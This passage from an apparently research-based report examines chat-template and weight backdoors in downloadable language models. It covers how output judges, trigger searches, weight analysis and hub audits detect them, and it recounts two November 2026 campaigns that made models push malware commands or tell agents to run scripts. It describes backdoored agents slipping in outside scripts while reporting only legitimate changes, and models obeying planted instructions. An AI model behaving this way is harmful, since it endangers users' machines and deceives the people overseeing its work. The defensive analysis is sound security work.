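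A common trigger makes the test far easier, and attackers have a reason to choose one. Fogel and colleagues picked phrases that the intended victims would type anyway, because the attacker isn't there to type them. A phrase that many victims type may well also appear in a few hundred realistic test prompts.

But *p* depends on the test prompts, which may look nothing like the victims' messages. People doing research often ask for references, but a standard set of trivia questions may include no such requests. A tester who sends only chat questions will never use the payment-form wording that triggered the backdoor in the shopping demonstration, so *p* is zero and sending more of those questions won't reveal it.

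Sending the same prompt many times doesn't help much either. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, trained backdoors into six open models and sent each one 20 ordinary prompts, ten times per prompt. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model set off a backdoor. That prompt, a request for help with lost credentials, was close in meaning to the triggers used in training and set off the backdoor all ten times. Repeating a prompt doesn't help at all with a dormant template backdoor.

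Hasan and Hossain did better by feeding each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. These chains drifted toward the material used in fine-tuning. One chain went from "Can you help me?" to questions about the user's data, and then to a backdoor about stealing data. Chains set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations, across five of the six models.

Half of the 20 starting prompts worked on Qwen-3, but none worked on Gemma-3. If each prompt had the same 19 percent chance of working on every model, a tester who tried all 20 would find about 99 percent of the backdoored models. An average detection rate doesn't show whether the test fails completely on some models.

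The experiment also favoured the method, since 80 percent of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. The drift comes from that training, so it should not occur with a template backdoor, which does not change the weights. A chain might still reach a template's trigger, but only if the model happened to write the trigger phrase in ordinary text.

### False alarms and live screening

A large test also gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In the example with 30,000 prompts, about three contain the trigger. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers would add about 300 false alarms. The tester could resend the flagged prompts, because a trigger that the template's code checks will fire every time. The tester could also run them with the original developer's template to see whether the odd behaviour goes away.

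If the judge screens answers while the model is in use, it checks every triggered answer, however rare the trigger, so the chance of catching any one of them is *q*. If *q* is 0.1, an average of nine triggered answers get through before the judge catches one. An online service could then withdraw the model for all its users. People who run a GGUF file on their own machines usually don't pool their results, and each of them might meet the trigger only once.

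The judge also has to act in time. In the shopping demonstration, the agent sent the card details before it typed anything into the payment form, so a judge that read only the finished session would have been too late to stop it.

### Recognising a malicious answer

A command for the user to run should be easy to spot in an answer to a general-knowledge question, which doesn't need one. A link to an unknown site should at least prompt a closer look. A person looking at the finished page would probably miss the hidden and encoded versions of the address that Fogel and colleagues tested. A judge that reads the raw text might flag them more readily than a plain link, because ordinary answers seldom contain invisible comments or strings of gibberish.

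False answers are much harder for a judge to catch. Fogel and colleagues asked a model what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him. With the clean template, the model correctly answered that he wanted his son to enter the priesthood, but when the backdoor was triggered, it answered that he wanted him to be a medical doctor. The false answer is fluent and plausible, with nothing suspicious in its wording.

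One wrong answer is weak evidence of a backdoor, even if the judge can recognize the error, because models also make mistakes without a backdoor. In that experiment, the models got about 10 percent of the questions wrong with the clean template. A batch of answers is much stronger evidence. At the average rates Fogel and colleagues measured, 20 questions with the trigger would produce about 17 wrong answers, compared with about two from the clean template. A tester comparing the two batches would notice the difference at once, but only if the tests included the trigger phrase.

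The coding agent that added an outside script to a web application presents a different problem. Fogel and colleagues ran it five times with the trigger and five times without. When the developer asked for a production-ready version, the agent reorganised the project, added build settings and updated the documentation, but it also inserted the script. It explained only the legitimate changes, and the agent platform did not flag the script.

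A judge that read only the explanation would find nothing false in it. To find the script, the judge would have to read the changed files, where one line among many legitimate edits loads it. Websites often load outside scripts, for instance to count visitors, so the line alone doesn't prove malice. The judge would do better if it also had the developer's request and checked whether each change served it.

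A model's written reasoning can reveal more than its answer. Fogel and colleagues report that whenever Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in a triggered AgentDojo run, its reasoning explicitly acknowledged the planted instruction and gave it priority before the model acted. A judge that read the reasoning would have had this evidence in plain English. But many applications hide or discard the reasoning, and many models don't write any.

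Some payloads look harmless in any single answer. If a model recommends a certain garden shop, the recommendation may be good advice. A judge could notice the bias only by comparing many answers and finding that the same shop keeps appearing. The fixed labels in *BadTemplate* are an intermediate case, since a judge could catch the wrong labels by classifying each text again, but this means repeating the model's task.

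### What tests of output judges have found

No published study appears to have tested an output judge on template backdoors. Fogel and colleagues used a judge only to count outputs that contained their own payload. The closest evidence comes from studies of weight backdoors, where researchers have also mostly told the judge what to look for.

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One type of backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, and another made them strongly negative whenever a trigger appeared. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, judged the answers. For the strongest Musk backdoor at each of six model sizes, it rated 55 to 100 percent of the answers about him as negative. Without the trigger, it flagged at most 3 percent of answers for either type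 of backdoor.

A small judge model can recognise a payload with few false alarms if it is asked a simple, specific question, but a defender who doesn't know the payload can't write that question.

Small judges can fail badly on harder questions. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model ignore marked passages, and used a judge to determine whether an answer drew on the hidden text. GPT-4.1 gave false positives 3 to 4 percent of the time, while a judge with 4 billion parameters did so 65 percent of the time.

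Russinovich also found that anyone who knows the trigger can expose this backdoor with a few questions. An ordinary model answered all eight questions about facts in marked passages, while a backdoored one answered none. Without the trigger, the outputs showed no sign of the backdoor. These two cases are the extremes of the formula, with *p* equal to one and zero respectively.

Hasan and Hossain used a list of keywords instead of a language model to recognise malicious outputs. The list raised two false alarms in chains from 120 combinations of a prompt and a clean model. One answer listed "surveillance cameras" among the uses of image recognition, and the other was part of a science-fiction story the model made up. A language model would probably have classified both as harmless.

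Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2025 method, asks a model to explain its answer step by step and then checks whether the explanation supports the answer. A backdoor that links a trigger directly to an answer should produce a mismatch. In most tests across several models and datasets, the method caught more than 80 percent of backdoored answers. It might catch a wrong label in the same way, but not a false answer that the model has supported with false reasoning.

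### Asking the model whether it has a backdoor

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by deploying backdoored instructions as custom GPTs and asking each assistant whether it showed backdoor behaviour. In the same prompt, they warned the assistant that hidden instructions might be influencing it, and told it to rely only on its externally observable behaviour, reveal none of its instructions, and answer with one of two labels.

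The assistants gave the correct answer every time for the word, sentence-structure and topic triggers from the 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues. For BadChain and DarkMind, which interfere with step-by-step reasoning, they missed the backdoor 40 percent of the time, twice as often as the separate auditor that read the same instructions. Assistants with clean instructions never reported a backdoor. These rates, too, come from only five repeats.

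The assistants had not yet done anything they could observe, so they were presumably relying on the instructions in their prompt, regardless of what the question told them to do. If so, the self-audit is a form of instruction screening, with the suspect model as the judge.

That would limit it to backdoors whose instruction is always in the prompt. This is true of a BadTemplate backdoor, but not of the design by Fogel and colleagues. When a user asks a model with the Fogel template whether it has a backdoor, the model receives a clean prompt and has no information about the template's other branch.

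Language models have also failed to identify backdoors in their own weights. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoors into two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, explained to them what a backdoor is and asked each to name its own trigger. Both scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured overlap with the true trigger. After the researchers trained the models on reversed examples, which lead from the bad answer back to the prompt, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even counting the best of 200 guesses.

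Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for proposing triggers that produced the bad behaviour. The model abruptly became able to name the trigger within a few training steps. Filters based on the recovered triggers detected triggered inputs with 95.6 percent accuracy on average. But the method requires knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for and training the suspect model further.

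### Searching for the trigger of a weight backdoor

A backdoor in the model's weights also stays inactive until its trigger appears, so the same probability formula applies. But the attacker had to train the backdoor into the model, and training leaves traces that can guide a search.

The simplest search tries many candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues collected about 24,000 random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and added the true trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million model runs. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

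These results are less useful to a defender than they look, because a real defender wouldn't know that the trigger was on the list and would have to know which behaviour to measure. Ranking first can also mean little. On one version of Qwen3-4B that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random candidates also changed the label. Hughes and colleagues also tried methods that use the model's gradients to strengthen a candidate step by step. These never recovered the planted trigger, but found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

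Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers in text the model has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. When Microsoft's researchers prompted such models with the special markers from their chat templates, the models often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out suspicious strings and scores each one, looking for those that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

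*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. When the backdoor instead produced insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

The method depends on the model outputting its training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each was related to the backdoor. It found only one related text, a question about a Harry Potter title, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

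BAIT, another method that Hasan and Hossain describe, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Training a model on a fixed malicious sentence makes each word in the sentence strongly predict the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word and follows the most likely continuations. On 153 models, it separated backdoored models from clean ones with an average score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

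### Confidence, internal activity and weights

Other detectors try to catch the trigger when it occurs in use by looking for signs other than the meaning of the answer. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the model's confidence in each token. If an attacker poisons 10 percent of 10,000 training examples and trains for three rounds, the model trains on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times. It memorizes the sentence and later produces it with abnormally steady confidence. ConfGuard flags an answer when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99 percent.

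The main tests covered three models and three datasets. Across the pairs of model and dataset, the average true positive rate ranged from 94 to 99.8 percent, and the average false positive rate from 1.4 to 18.6 percent. The check added almost no time. The payload in those tests was always the same command, and two other fixed sentences gave similar results when used as the payload. If the payload is a false answer, it differs from question to question, so there is no memorised sentence to detect.

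A model's internal activity can also reveal a trigger. *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study from the French research institute Inria, used harmless backdoors that switched models from English to French or German. It reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, though features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simpler detectors that recognised when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance. It cautions that a different model family, or a backdoor trained against the detector, might not show the same signs.

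These methods all run the suspect model, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with the same measurement on several clean fine-tuned models. This comparison is essential because even unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model produce similar token rankings.

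For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. Khilar also showed that an attacker who trained against the measurement could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The study did not cover models much above a billion parameters, and Khilar notes that TrojAI, a research programme on detecting such backdoors, concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

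### Why the weights cannot reveal a template backdoor

Two GGUF files can have identical weights even if one contains the developer's template and the other a backdoored template. Any method that examines only the weights must give the same result for both. In Khilar's method, the difference between the suspect and the base model would be zero everywhere, apart from any rounding introduced by quantization.

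Methods that run the model have more evidence, but several of them depend on traces of training that a template backdoor doesn't leave. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model reproducing poisoned examples, and BAIT relies on a learned payload, but a model with a template backdoor has neither. ConfGuard might flag a long web address if the model copied it from the planted instruction with great confidence, but it might equally flag a legitimate address copied from an ordinary system prompt.

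Weight backdoors also tend to respond to approximate triggers, which makes them easier to find. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, was often enough to activate the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The template by Fogel and colleagues responds only to the complete phrase. Searching all three-word phrases from a 24,000-word list would mean testing about 14 trillion candidates.

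### Testing through the shipped template

Testing the outputs can reveal a template backdoor if the tester runs the model with the template that came in the file. But a tester who loads the weights into a standard test program may easily use that program's template or the one from the developer's repository. The malicious branch then never runs, and the model passes as clean even if the test prompts contain the trigger. The test has to run the model the way the user's software will, which includes using the same template.

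Even when the tester runs the shipped template, a test prompt still has to contain the trigger. But unlike a weight backdoor, a template backdoor has its trigger written down. A program could list the phrases that the template searches for in the user's message and build a set of test prompts around each one, so that *p* is one for each set. With a *q* of 0.1, 29 prompts would then give a 95 percent chance of a hit, compared with about 300,000 when one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger.

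The test prompts also have to suit the payload. Factual questions would expose an instruction to give false answers, but the backdoor in the coding agent would show only if the tester asked for a web application and had the judge read the files. A BadTemplate backdoor has no line of code that searches for the trigger, so a person or a language model would have to find the trigger in the English text of the system prompt.

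Anyone who has gone that far has already read the suspicious part of the template. Running the test is still worthwhile when the text doesn't make the effect clear, because it shows how the model responds to the instruction.

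## Audits of all public templates, and the attacks found in November 2026

Chat templates are short, and anyone can read those on a public hub, so checking all of them is feasible. At least four groups have gone through the GGUF templates on Hugging Face since 2024. The first three found nothing worse than tests and demonstrations. The fourth found five malicious repositories in November 2026, none more than a week old.

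### Four audits

Hugging Face carried out the first audit in May 2024, soon after Peng's code attack became public. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) describes a script that ran each template in Jinja2's sandbox to see what it did, and also searched the text for suspicious strings. The audit covered more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 46,000 of which had a template. The string search flagged about 70 models for a closer look, but the audit found only one dangerous template, Peng's own demonstration. The audit counted a template as dangerous only if it could run code on the host computer, so it would have classed a template backdoor as harmless.

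In January 2026 the data-analysis company Splunk searched templates for instructions to the model instead. At the time, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from over 2,500 accounts. Splunk's program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file. Rewriting the program in Rust made it better at handling many files at once and cut the time per repository from up to two minutes to about ten seconds. Removing duplicates and noise left around 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting.

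Splunk defined a concerning template as one that differs significantly from the template on the repository's page, especially if it adds instructions that the page doesn't disclose. Most of the differences it found were stylistic or came from uploaders adapting the template to other software. Splunk concluded that template poisoning was "plausible but currently unexploited".

Fifty is far fewer than the roughly 2,600 models with distinct templates that Pillar Security counted in the same month. Splunk doesn't explain in detail how it got down to fifty. The method matters because the backdoor by Fogel and colleagues adds fewer than ten lines, so an audit that groups similar templates could easily treat a poisoned one as a variant of the clean original.

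*Canary* analyses the structure of a template's code without running it. Of the 24 malicious templates in the project's own count, 20 could run code on the host if a vulnerable program loaded them. The other four changed the model's behaviour without running code.

The documentation for a later version, *c4nary*, is more detailed. The developer started with a fixed list of 192,032 repositories. The tool found templates in 137,698 of them, and the developer analysed one from each. Another 52,378 had a readable file but no template, 838 had neither a GGUF file nor a template, and the tool could not read or access the remaining 1,118.

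A template fails the audit if it contains code for attacking the host, invisible characters, or a branch that adds an instruction depending on a message's content. Templates in 28 repositories failed. In 24 of those repositories the templates could run code, and the other four contained template backdoors. The developer describes all 28 as probable tests, demonstrations or research samples. One of the four backdoors, in a repository with "test" in its name, added an instruction for the model to include a link without mentioning why.

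The developer reviewed all 28 and counted no false positives. However, the developer had changed the rules whenever a harmless model triggered one, so the tool was tested on much the same models used to tune it, which makes the result less impressive. Many of the 137,698 templates are also copies of one another, so the number of independent cases is far smaller.

The fourth audit is by Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for harmful templates and programs hidden in the model files. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings, 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF models, and the scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. After a manual review removed repositories for security testing and research samples, five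 malicious models remained. They had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

| Audit | Date | Scope | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May 2024 | About 46,000 models with templates | Code that attacks the host | 1, a demonstration |
| Splunk | January 2026 | About 157,000 models, reduced to some 50 templates | Undisclosed instructions that differ from the repository's page | 0 |
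| *c4nary* | 2026 | 137,698 templates | Code that attacks the host, invisible characters or a conditional planted instruction | 28, all apparently tests or research |
| Malspark | 26 November 2026 | 572,184 templates | Harmful templates and hidden programs, without tests and research samples | 5 |

### Why the counts differ

The number of malicious templates found fell from 28 to five, even though four times as many templates were examined. This is mainly because *c4nary* classifies templates by what they can do, while Malspark classifies them by what their uploaders were apparently trying to do. If *c4nary*'s developer had also left out tests and research samples, the result would have been zero, the same as Splunk's.

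Malspark's definition is better for estimating the number of attackers. *c4nary*'s is arguably more useful to someone choosing a model to download, because a researcher's forgotten test file gives the same hidden instruction to anyone who runs it.

It is also unclear how to classify the code-running templates, since they are dangerous only in certain programs. *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* reports a 2026 flaw in SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run models on servers. The flaw is similar to the one in old versions of llama-cpp-python, so JFrog's description of those versions as the only publicly known case in which loading a GGUF model sets off such an attack is out of date. A template that an auditor could reasonably have dismissed as left over from 2024 may therefore be dangerous again.

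The audits also differ in what they count. A GGUF repository often holds several files, each with its own template. *c4nary* examined only one template per repository, so it could have missed a poisoned file next to a clean one. Malspark's total equals about two and a half templates per GGUF repository.

Timing explains the remaining differences between the audits' findings. The attackers uploaded all five models described in Malspark between 21 and 24 November, ten months after Splunk's audit. The uploads probably came after *c4nary*'s audit too, since its list has about 34,000 fewer repositories than Malspark counted. Splunk may have been right in January that nobody was exploiting the method.

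Even Malspark's scan covered only what was online that day. No audit in the table includes the fake Llama model that JFrog caught on 24 November, which also had a malicious template. Hugging Face had disabled that account's repositories two days before Malspark's scan.

### Two campaigns

The five models belonged to two accounts. All were advertised as "uncensored" or with similar words, meaning that someone had removed the original model's tendency to refuse requests. People who want such a model usually can't get it from the original developer, so they have to trust a stranger's copy.

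An account called Mir2k appeared on 22 November and created 14 repositories that day. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon, presumably so that the account would be ready when users searched for them. The account uploaded working models to the other two on 22 and 24 November. Each model file also contained an unrelated Windows program, but the templates were clean.

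On 26 November the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a system message telling the model to begin every answer with a command. Running the command unpacked and started the hidden program, which could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. The attack worked only if the user ran the unexplained command, because loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

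Mir2k's template wasn't strictly a backdoor, because it had no trigger and the command appeared in every answer. This made it much easier to detect than the designs that researchers have tested. Anyone who asked the model a single question through its own template would have seen the command, as would any output judge. But *c4nary*'s strictest behavioural rule applies only to templates with a branch that depends on the content of a message, so a planted instruction that is always present would draw at most a warning.

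The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model aimed at security professionals. This template did contain a trigger, a phrase that begins many ordinary questions. When the user's message included it, the template added a false system instruction for agents with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

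This is almost exactly the template backdoor that Fogel and colleagues had described, used against agents. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security article, notes that the attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. The model's small size may have limited the damage, since even the larger Qwen3-8B mostly failed to carry out the attacker's goal in the AgentDojo tests.

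The trigger was too common to have been chosen for secrecy. A tester who sent twenty everyday questions would probably have hit it. But the model couldn't run anything in an ordinary chat window without tools, so the test would have shown the harm only if the tester had set the model up as an agent or had a judge that noticed an odd attempt to call a tool.

The two Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, and the three timdedid copies had 482. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article corrects this, since Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Many downloaders may never have run the command or used an agent. According to KIberblick, the number of infected computers is unknown.

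### What the scanners showed, and the takedown

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) and ThreatRoundup both report that antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the live files in Düzgün's tests. Neither account describes what Hugging Face's own badges showed, so one of the hub's scanners may have displayed a warning, though it didn't stop the downloads if it did.

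The hub probably showed no warnings for either campaign. A GGUF file contains no pickle, and neither campaign's template needed the kind of code that Protect AI's template rule covers. Only antivirus software had a realistic chance of catching Mir2k, because each file contained a Windows program. But KIberblick notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion parameters, which take up more than 2 gigabytes even at two bits each, so the scan probably skipped it.

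Because of that limit, the lack of a warning on most local models may only mean that ClamAV did not scan the file. Files under 2 gigabytes are mostly small or heavily compressed models.

All five repositories were still online on 27 November, when Düzgün published the findings. Faisal reported that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day for breaching its content policy, and KIberblick confirmed this on 29 November by querying the hub's API. Downloads had reached 2,807, which was 379 more than in Düzgün's count. Local Model Watch still marked the story as unconfirmed on 29 November because Hugging Face had not publicly backed the findings. The takedown is strong evidence that something was wrong with the repositories, but it doesn't confirm every detail of the analysis.

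The timdedid model was also on Ollama's hub, where KIberblick found it still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, KIberblick compared its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, with the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, and the two matched. On 2 December ThreatRoundup still listed the Ollama copy among the affected models and did not mention its removal.

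### A verdict applies to one version

On 25 November, a Mir2k template was clean, and any competent check by a scanner, a language model or a person would have found it clean. A day later, the same repository, with the same name and weights, had a template that instructed the model to hand out malware. The earlier verdict was correct when it was made, but it no longer applied.

An audit's findings also depend on when it runs. On 25 November, Malspark would have found three malicious models from the templates alone, instead of five. The search for hidden programs might still have caught the other two, because the Windows program was in the files from the start. The scan happened to fall on the day Mir2k changed the templates. If an audit runs every *T* days and an attacker changes a template at a random time, the next audit comes *T*/2 days later on average, so a monthly audit would leave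 the template online for about 15 days on average.

The five models had 1,502 downloads when Malspark scanned them on 26 November and 2,428 a day later, an increase of 62 percent, almost all of it for the Mir2k models. At a similar pace, a fifteen-day delay would have led to thousands more downloads.

Running audits more often helps only up to a point, because a full pass takes time. At Splunk's rate of ten seconds per repository, reading 156,838 repositories one after another would take about 18 days. Parallel downloads shorten this, but Splunk also ran into the hub's download rate limits. The hub itself doesn't face those limits and can detect when a file changes. Hugging Face already repeats its malware scan after each change. If it also checked templates then, the delay before a changed template is checked would shrink from days to the wait in the scan queue.

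A change to a published model doesn't alter copies people have already downloaded, so those who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template that leads to it. They get the changed template if they download the model again or if their software fetches the newest version automatically. KIberblick therefore advises teams to record the exact version and hash of each file they have checked, distribute that file internally, and check every new version. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was checked, so it can't reveal a mistake in that check.

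Takedowns are similarly uneven. Disabling a repository stops new downloads from it but leaves copies on users' disks and on other hubs. The copy on Ollama stayed up at least a day longer than the originals. KIberblick could identify it easily because the file was identical. If someone had converted the model again with different compression, the hash would have changed, and identifying the copy would have required examining the template itself.

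### False alarms and human review

Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. (Five is a minimum, since Malspark could count only what its rules flagged and its manual review confirmed.)

A scanner that catches all five malicious repositories but has a false positive rate of 1 percent would also flag about 2,263 of the 226,305 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 450 would be real. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all once would take roughly 189 hours, or nearly five working weeks. A reviewer who has cleared 400 harmless templates in a row is also unlikely to give the next one much attention.

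Most of that work is repetition, however, because uploaders generally keep the template that came with the model. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. If the hub checks each distinct text once, a false positive rate of 1 percent gives about 31 false alarms, which one person could read in an afternoon.

| False positive rate | False alarms, checking every GGUF repository | False alarms, checking each distinct template once |
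|---|---|---|
| 35% | about 79,000 | about 1,100 |
| 1% | about 2,263 | about 31 |
| 0.29% | about 656 | about 9 |

The highest and lowest rates in the table come from *c4nary*. Its rate of warnings about suspicious behaviour, which are weaker than failures and only flag a template for manual review, fell from 35 percent to 0.29 percent after tuning. Practically all of these warnings concerned harmless templates, so the figures are a fair guide to how many false alarms such a check can cause before and after it is adjusted to real templates. Hugging Face's string search in 2024 had a rate similar to the tuned version's, with about 70 alarms for some 46,000 templates, or 0.15 percent.

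A hub can check each distinct template text once without making poisoned templates harder to find, because an attacker who adds an instruction to a template creates a new text, which the hub would also check. This holds only if the hub compares texts exactly. Grouping similar templates would save more work but could hide the few lines an attacker added.

The figure of 31 is still rough, because the count of distinct templates is from April and the count of repositories is from November, and the number of distinct templates has presumably grown since. False alarms are also unevenly distributed. If a scanner wrongly flags a popular model's template, it flags every exact copy, possibly thousands, but a reviewer has to read the text only once. A false alarm on a rare template affects a single repository and takes the reviewer just as long.

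Once someone has worked through the backlog, only new texts need attention. The number of texts rose from about 2,600 in January to 3,130 in April, or roughly six a day, assuming that the two counts are comparable. At that pace, a scanner with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise one false alarm every two or three weeks. A hub could manage with a much higher rate, since even at *c4nary*'s original 35 percent, a reviewer would have about two templates a day to read.

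This makes a strict rule more attractive than it looks in the first column of the table. Tuning a scanner to raise fewer alarms is usually meant to save reviewers work, but it can also make the scanner miss more attacks. *c4nary*'s developer says it still detected malicious templates after the changes, but the audit has no complete list of them to test this against. With only a handful of new texts a day, a hub could have a person read every template that adds any instruction of its own.

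The reviewer's decision is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. A template that tells an agent to download and run a script is easy to judge. For others, like the template that planted a link, the decision depends on who uploaded the model and why, and Malspark had to resolve such cases by manual review before reaching its count of five. A hub would also need a policy for research samples, because as long as they look like any other model, someone will eventually download one by mistake. It could leave them online with a prominent warning, or ask researchers to restrict access to them.

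## Comparing, scanning and replacing templates

A user who runs one downloaded model has an easier task than a hub that checks hundreds of thousands. The template is short, the developer's version is often public, and the user can choose which template the model uses. The user can therefore compare the bundled template with the developer's, scan it for suspicious logic, or replace it.

### Comparison with the developer's template

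Fogel and colleagues released a small program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes, which match only if the templates are identical. If the hashes differ, the program prints the added or removed lines and a similarity score. It also returns a code that other software can read, so a company can automatically block a model with an unexpected template from deployment.

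Suppose a converter prefers British spelling and also wants to tidy up stray spaces. Written in plain English instead of Jinja2, the comparison might look like this, with a plus sign for each added line and a minus sign for each removed one:

```
+ if the conversation has no system prompt:
+     write "Use British spelling." as the system prompt
  for each message:
      write the speaker's marker
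-     write the message
+     write the message without spaces at either end
      write the end marker
  write the marker that opens the assistant's turn
```

A reviewer only has to judge the four marked lines, even if the template is as long as Gemma 4's, which has 250 lines. Both changes are harmless, but the first adds an instruction, so the reviewer would want to know why it is there.

The similarity score is less useful because a short backdoor barely lowers it. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. If someone adds a 60-character backdoor to a template of 4,000 characters, the score is 8,000 / 8,060, or 99.3 percent. With a 300-character backdoor, it is still 96.4 percent.

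Comparing a template with a known good copy doesn't require knowing what an attack looks like. Elliott notes that a template can also do harm by removing text, for example by dropping the system prompt that holds a company's safety rules. A line-by-line comparison shows a missing line as clearly as an added one, and the hashes also reveal changes a person can't see on screen, such as invisible characters. Elliott considers comparison with a known good copy the only reliable way to catch a one-line change.

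The comparison is only as reliable as the reference copy, though. KIberblick advises people to reach a model through the link on its developer's website, because anyone can put a famous model's name in a repository's name. The template being checked has to come from the downloaded file itself, since the hub's web page may show a different file's template. A GGUF file can also hold more than one template, so a complete comparison covers them all. Splunk found separate templates for tool use.

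### How often honest templates differ

*ggufdoctor*, an open-source tool for finding broken templates, compares the prompts that templates produce rather than the templates' text. It runs the original and converted templates on the same ten conversations, so it ignores rewrites that make no difference to the model. In September 2026, its developer surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, with at most two from any publisher.

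The developer could compare 185 of them with their originals, and 26 (14.1 percent) produced a different prompt. In 20 of the 26, the prompts differed when the conversation involved tools. One of the 26 was Qwen's own GGUF release of its Qwen2.5-3B model. According to *ggufdoctor*'s documentation, publishers often edit templates to work around a bug or add tool calling, and sometimes change them by accident.

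A hub that flagged every difference as suspicious would therefore flag about one in seven of these popular models. It would flag more if it compared the templates' text, because cosmetic changes would also count as differences.

Of the 215 repositories that the survey couldn't compare, 41 did not contain chat models. The other 174 had no original that the tool could read:

- 71 named no base model.
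- 59 named one that no longer exists on the hub.
- 23 came from a model whose licence restricts access.
- 21 came from a model without a published template.

That is nearly half of the chat models in the survey. A person could find some of these originals by hand, but an automatic check would have nothing to compare the files with.

Comparing prompts is also the wrong way to find a dormant backdoor like Fogel and colleagues', because *ggufdoctor* would report no difference unless one of its ten conversations happened to contain the trigger. Comparing the templates' text is better for finding backdoors, even though it also flags cosmetic differences.

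### Keeping a list of approved versions

Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparison can work on a large scale. Companies add their own system prompts and safety rules to templates and adjust the markers, and a comparison with the developer's version would flag all of these changes.

This is a good objection to a hub relying on comparison alone, because the hub can't know why thousands of strangers edited their templates. It is much weaker for a company, which knows what it changed. The company can review its altered template once, store the hash in a list of approved versions, and compare every new copy with the list. It then only needs to examine mismatches, which mean that someone has changed the template since the review. A team that had approved one of Mir2k's clean templates on 25 November would have got a mismatch when it downloaded the model again after the attack began.

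*c4nary* can save such a record and report later differences. It also lets a team accept a particular warning if they give a written reason. The acceptance applies to one finding at one place in the template, so if someone inserts a line above it, the warning returns and must be reviewed again.

The main drawback is upkeep. Developers revise their templates after release, sometimes to fix bugs, and someone has to review each revision before adding it to the list. Any mistake the first reviewer made also stays in the list.

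### Scanning for the pattern of a backdoor

A scanner can do without an original if it knows what a backdoor usually looks like. The one that Fogel and colleagues propose for hubs looks for three elements together:

1. a loop over the messages in the conversation;
2. a condition that tests the user's message for a particular string;
3. text that the template adds to the system prompt when the condition holds.

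Each of the three elements is harmless alone, and even the combination can be harmless. The template by Guigand and colleagues, for example, has all three because it changes an instruction in the system prompt when it finds a documented tag in the user's message. Fogel and colleagues therefore also require suspicious wording, such as a claim of special authority, a web address or an order to keep something secret.

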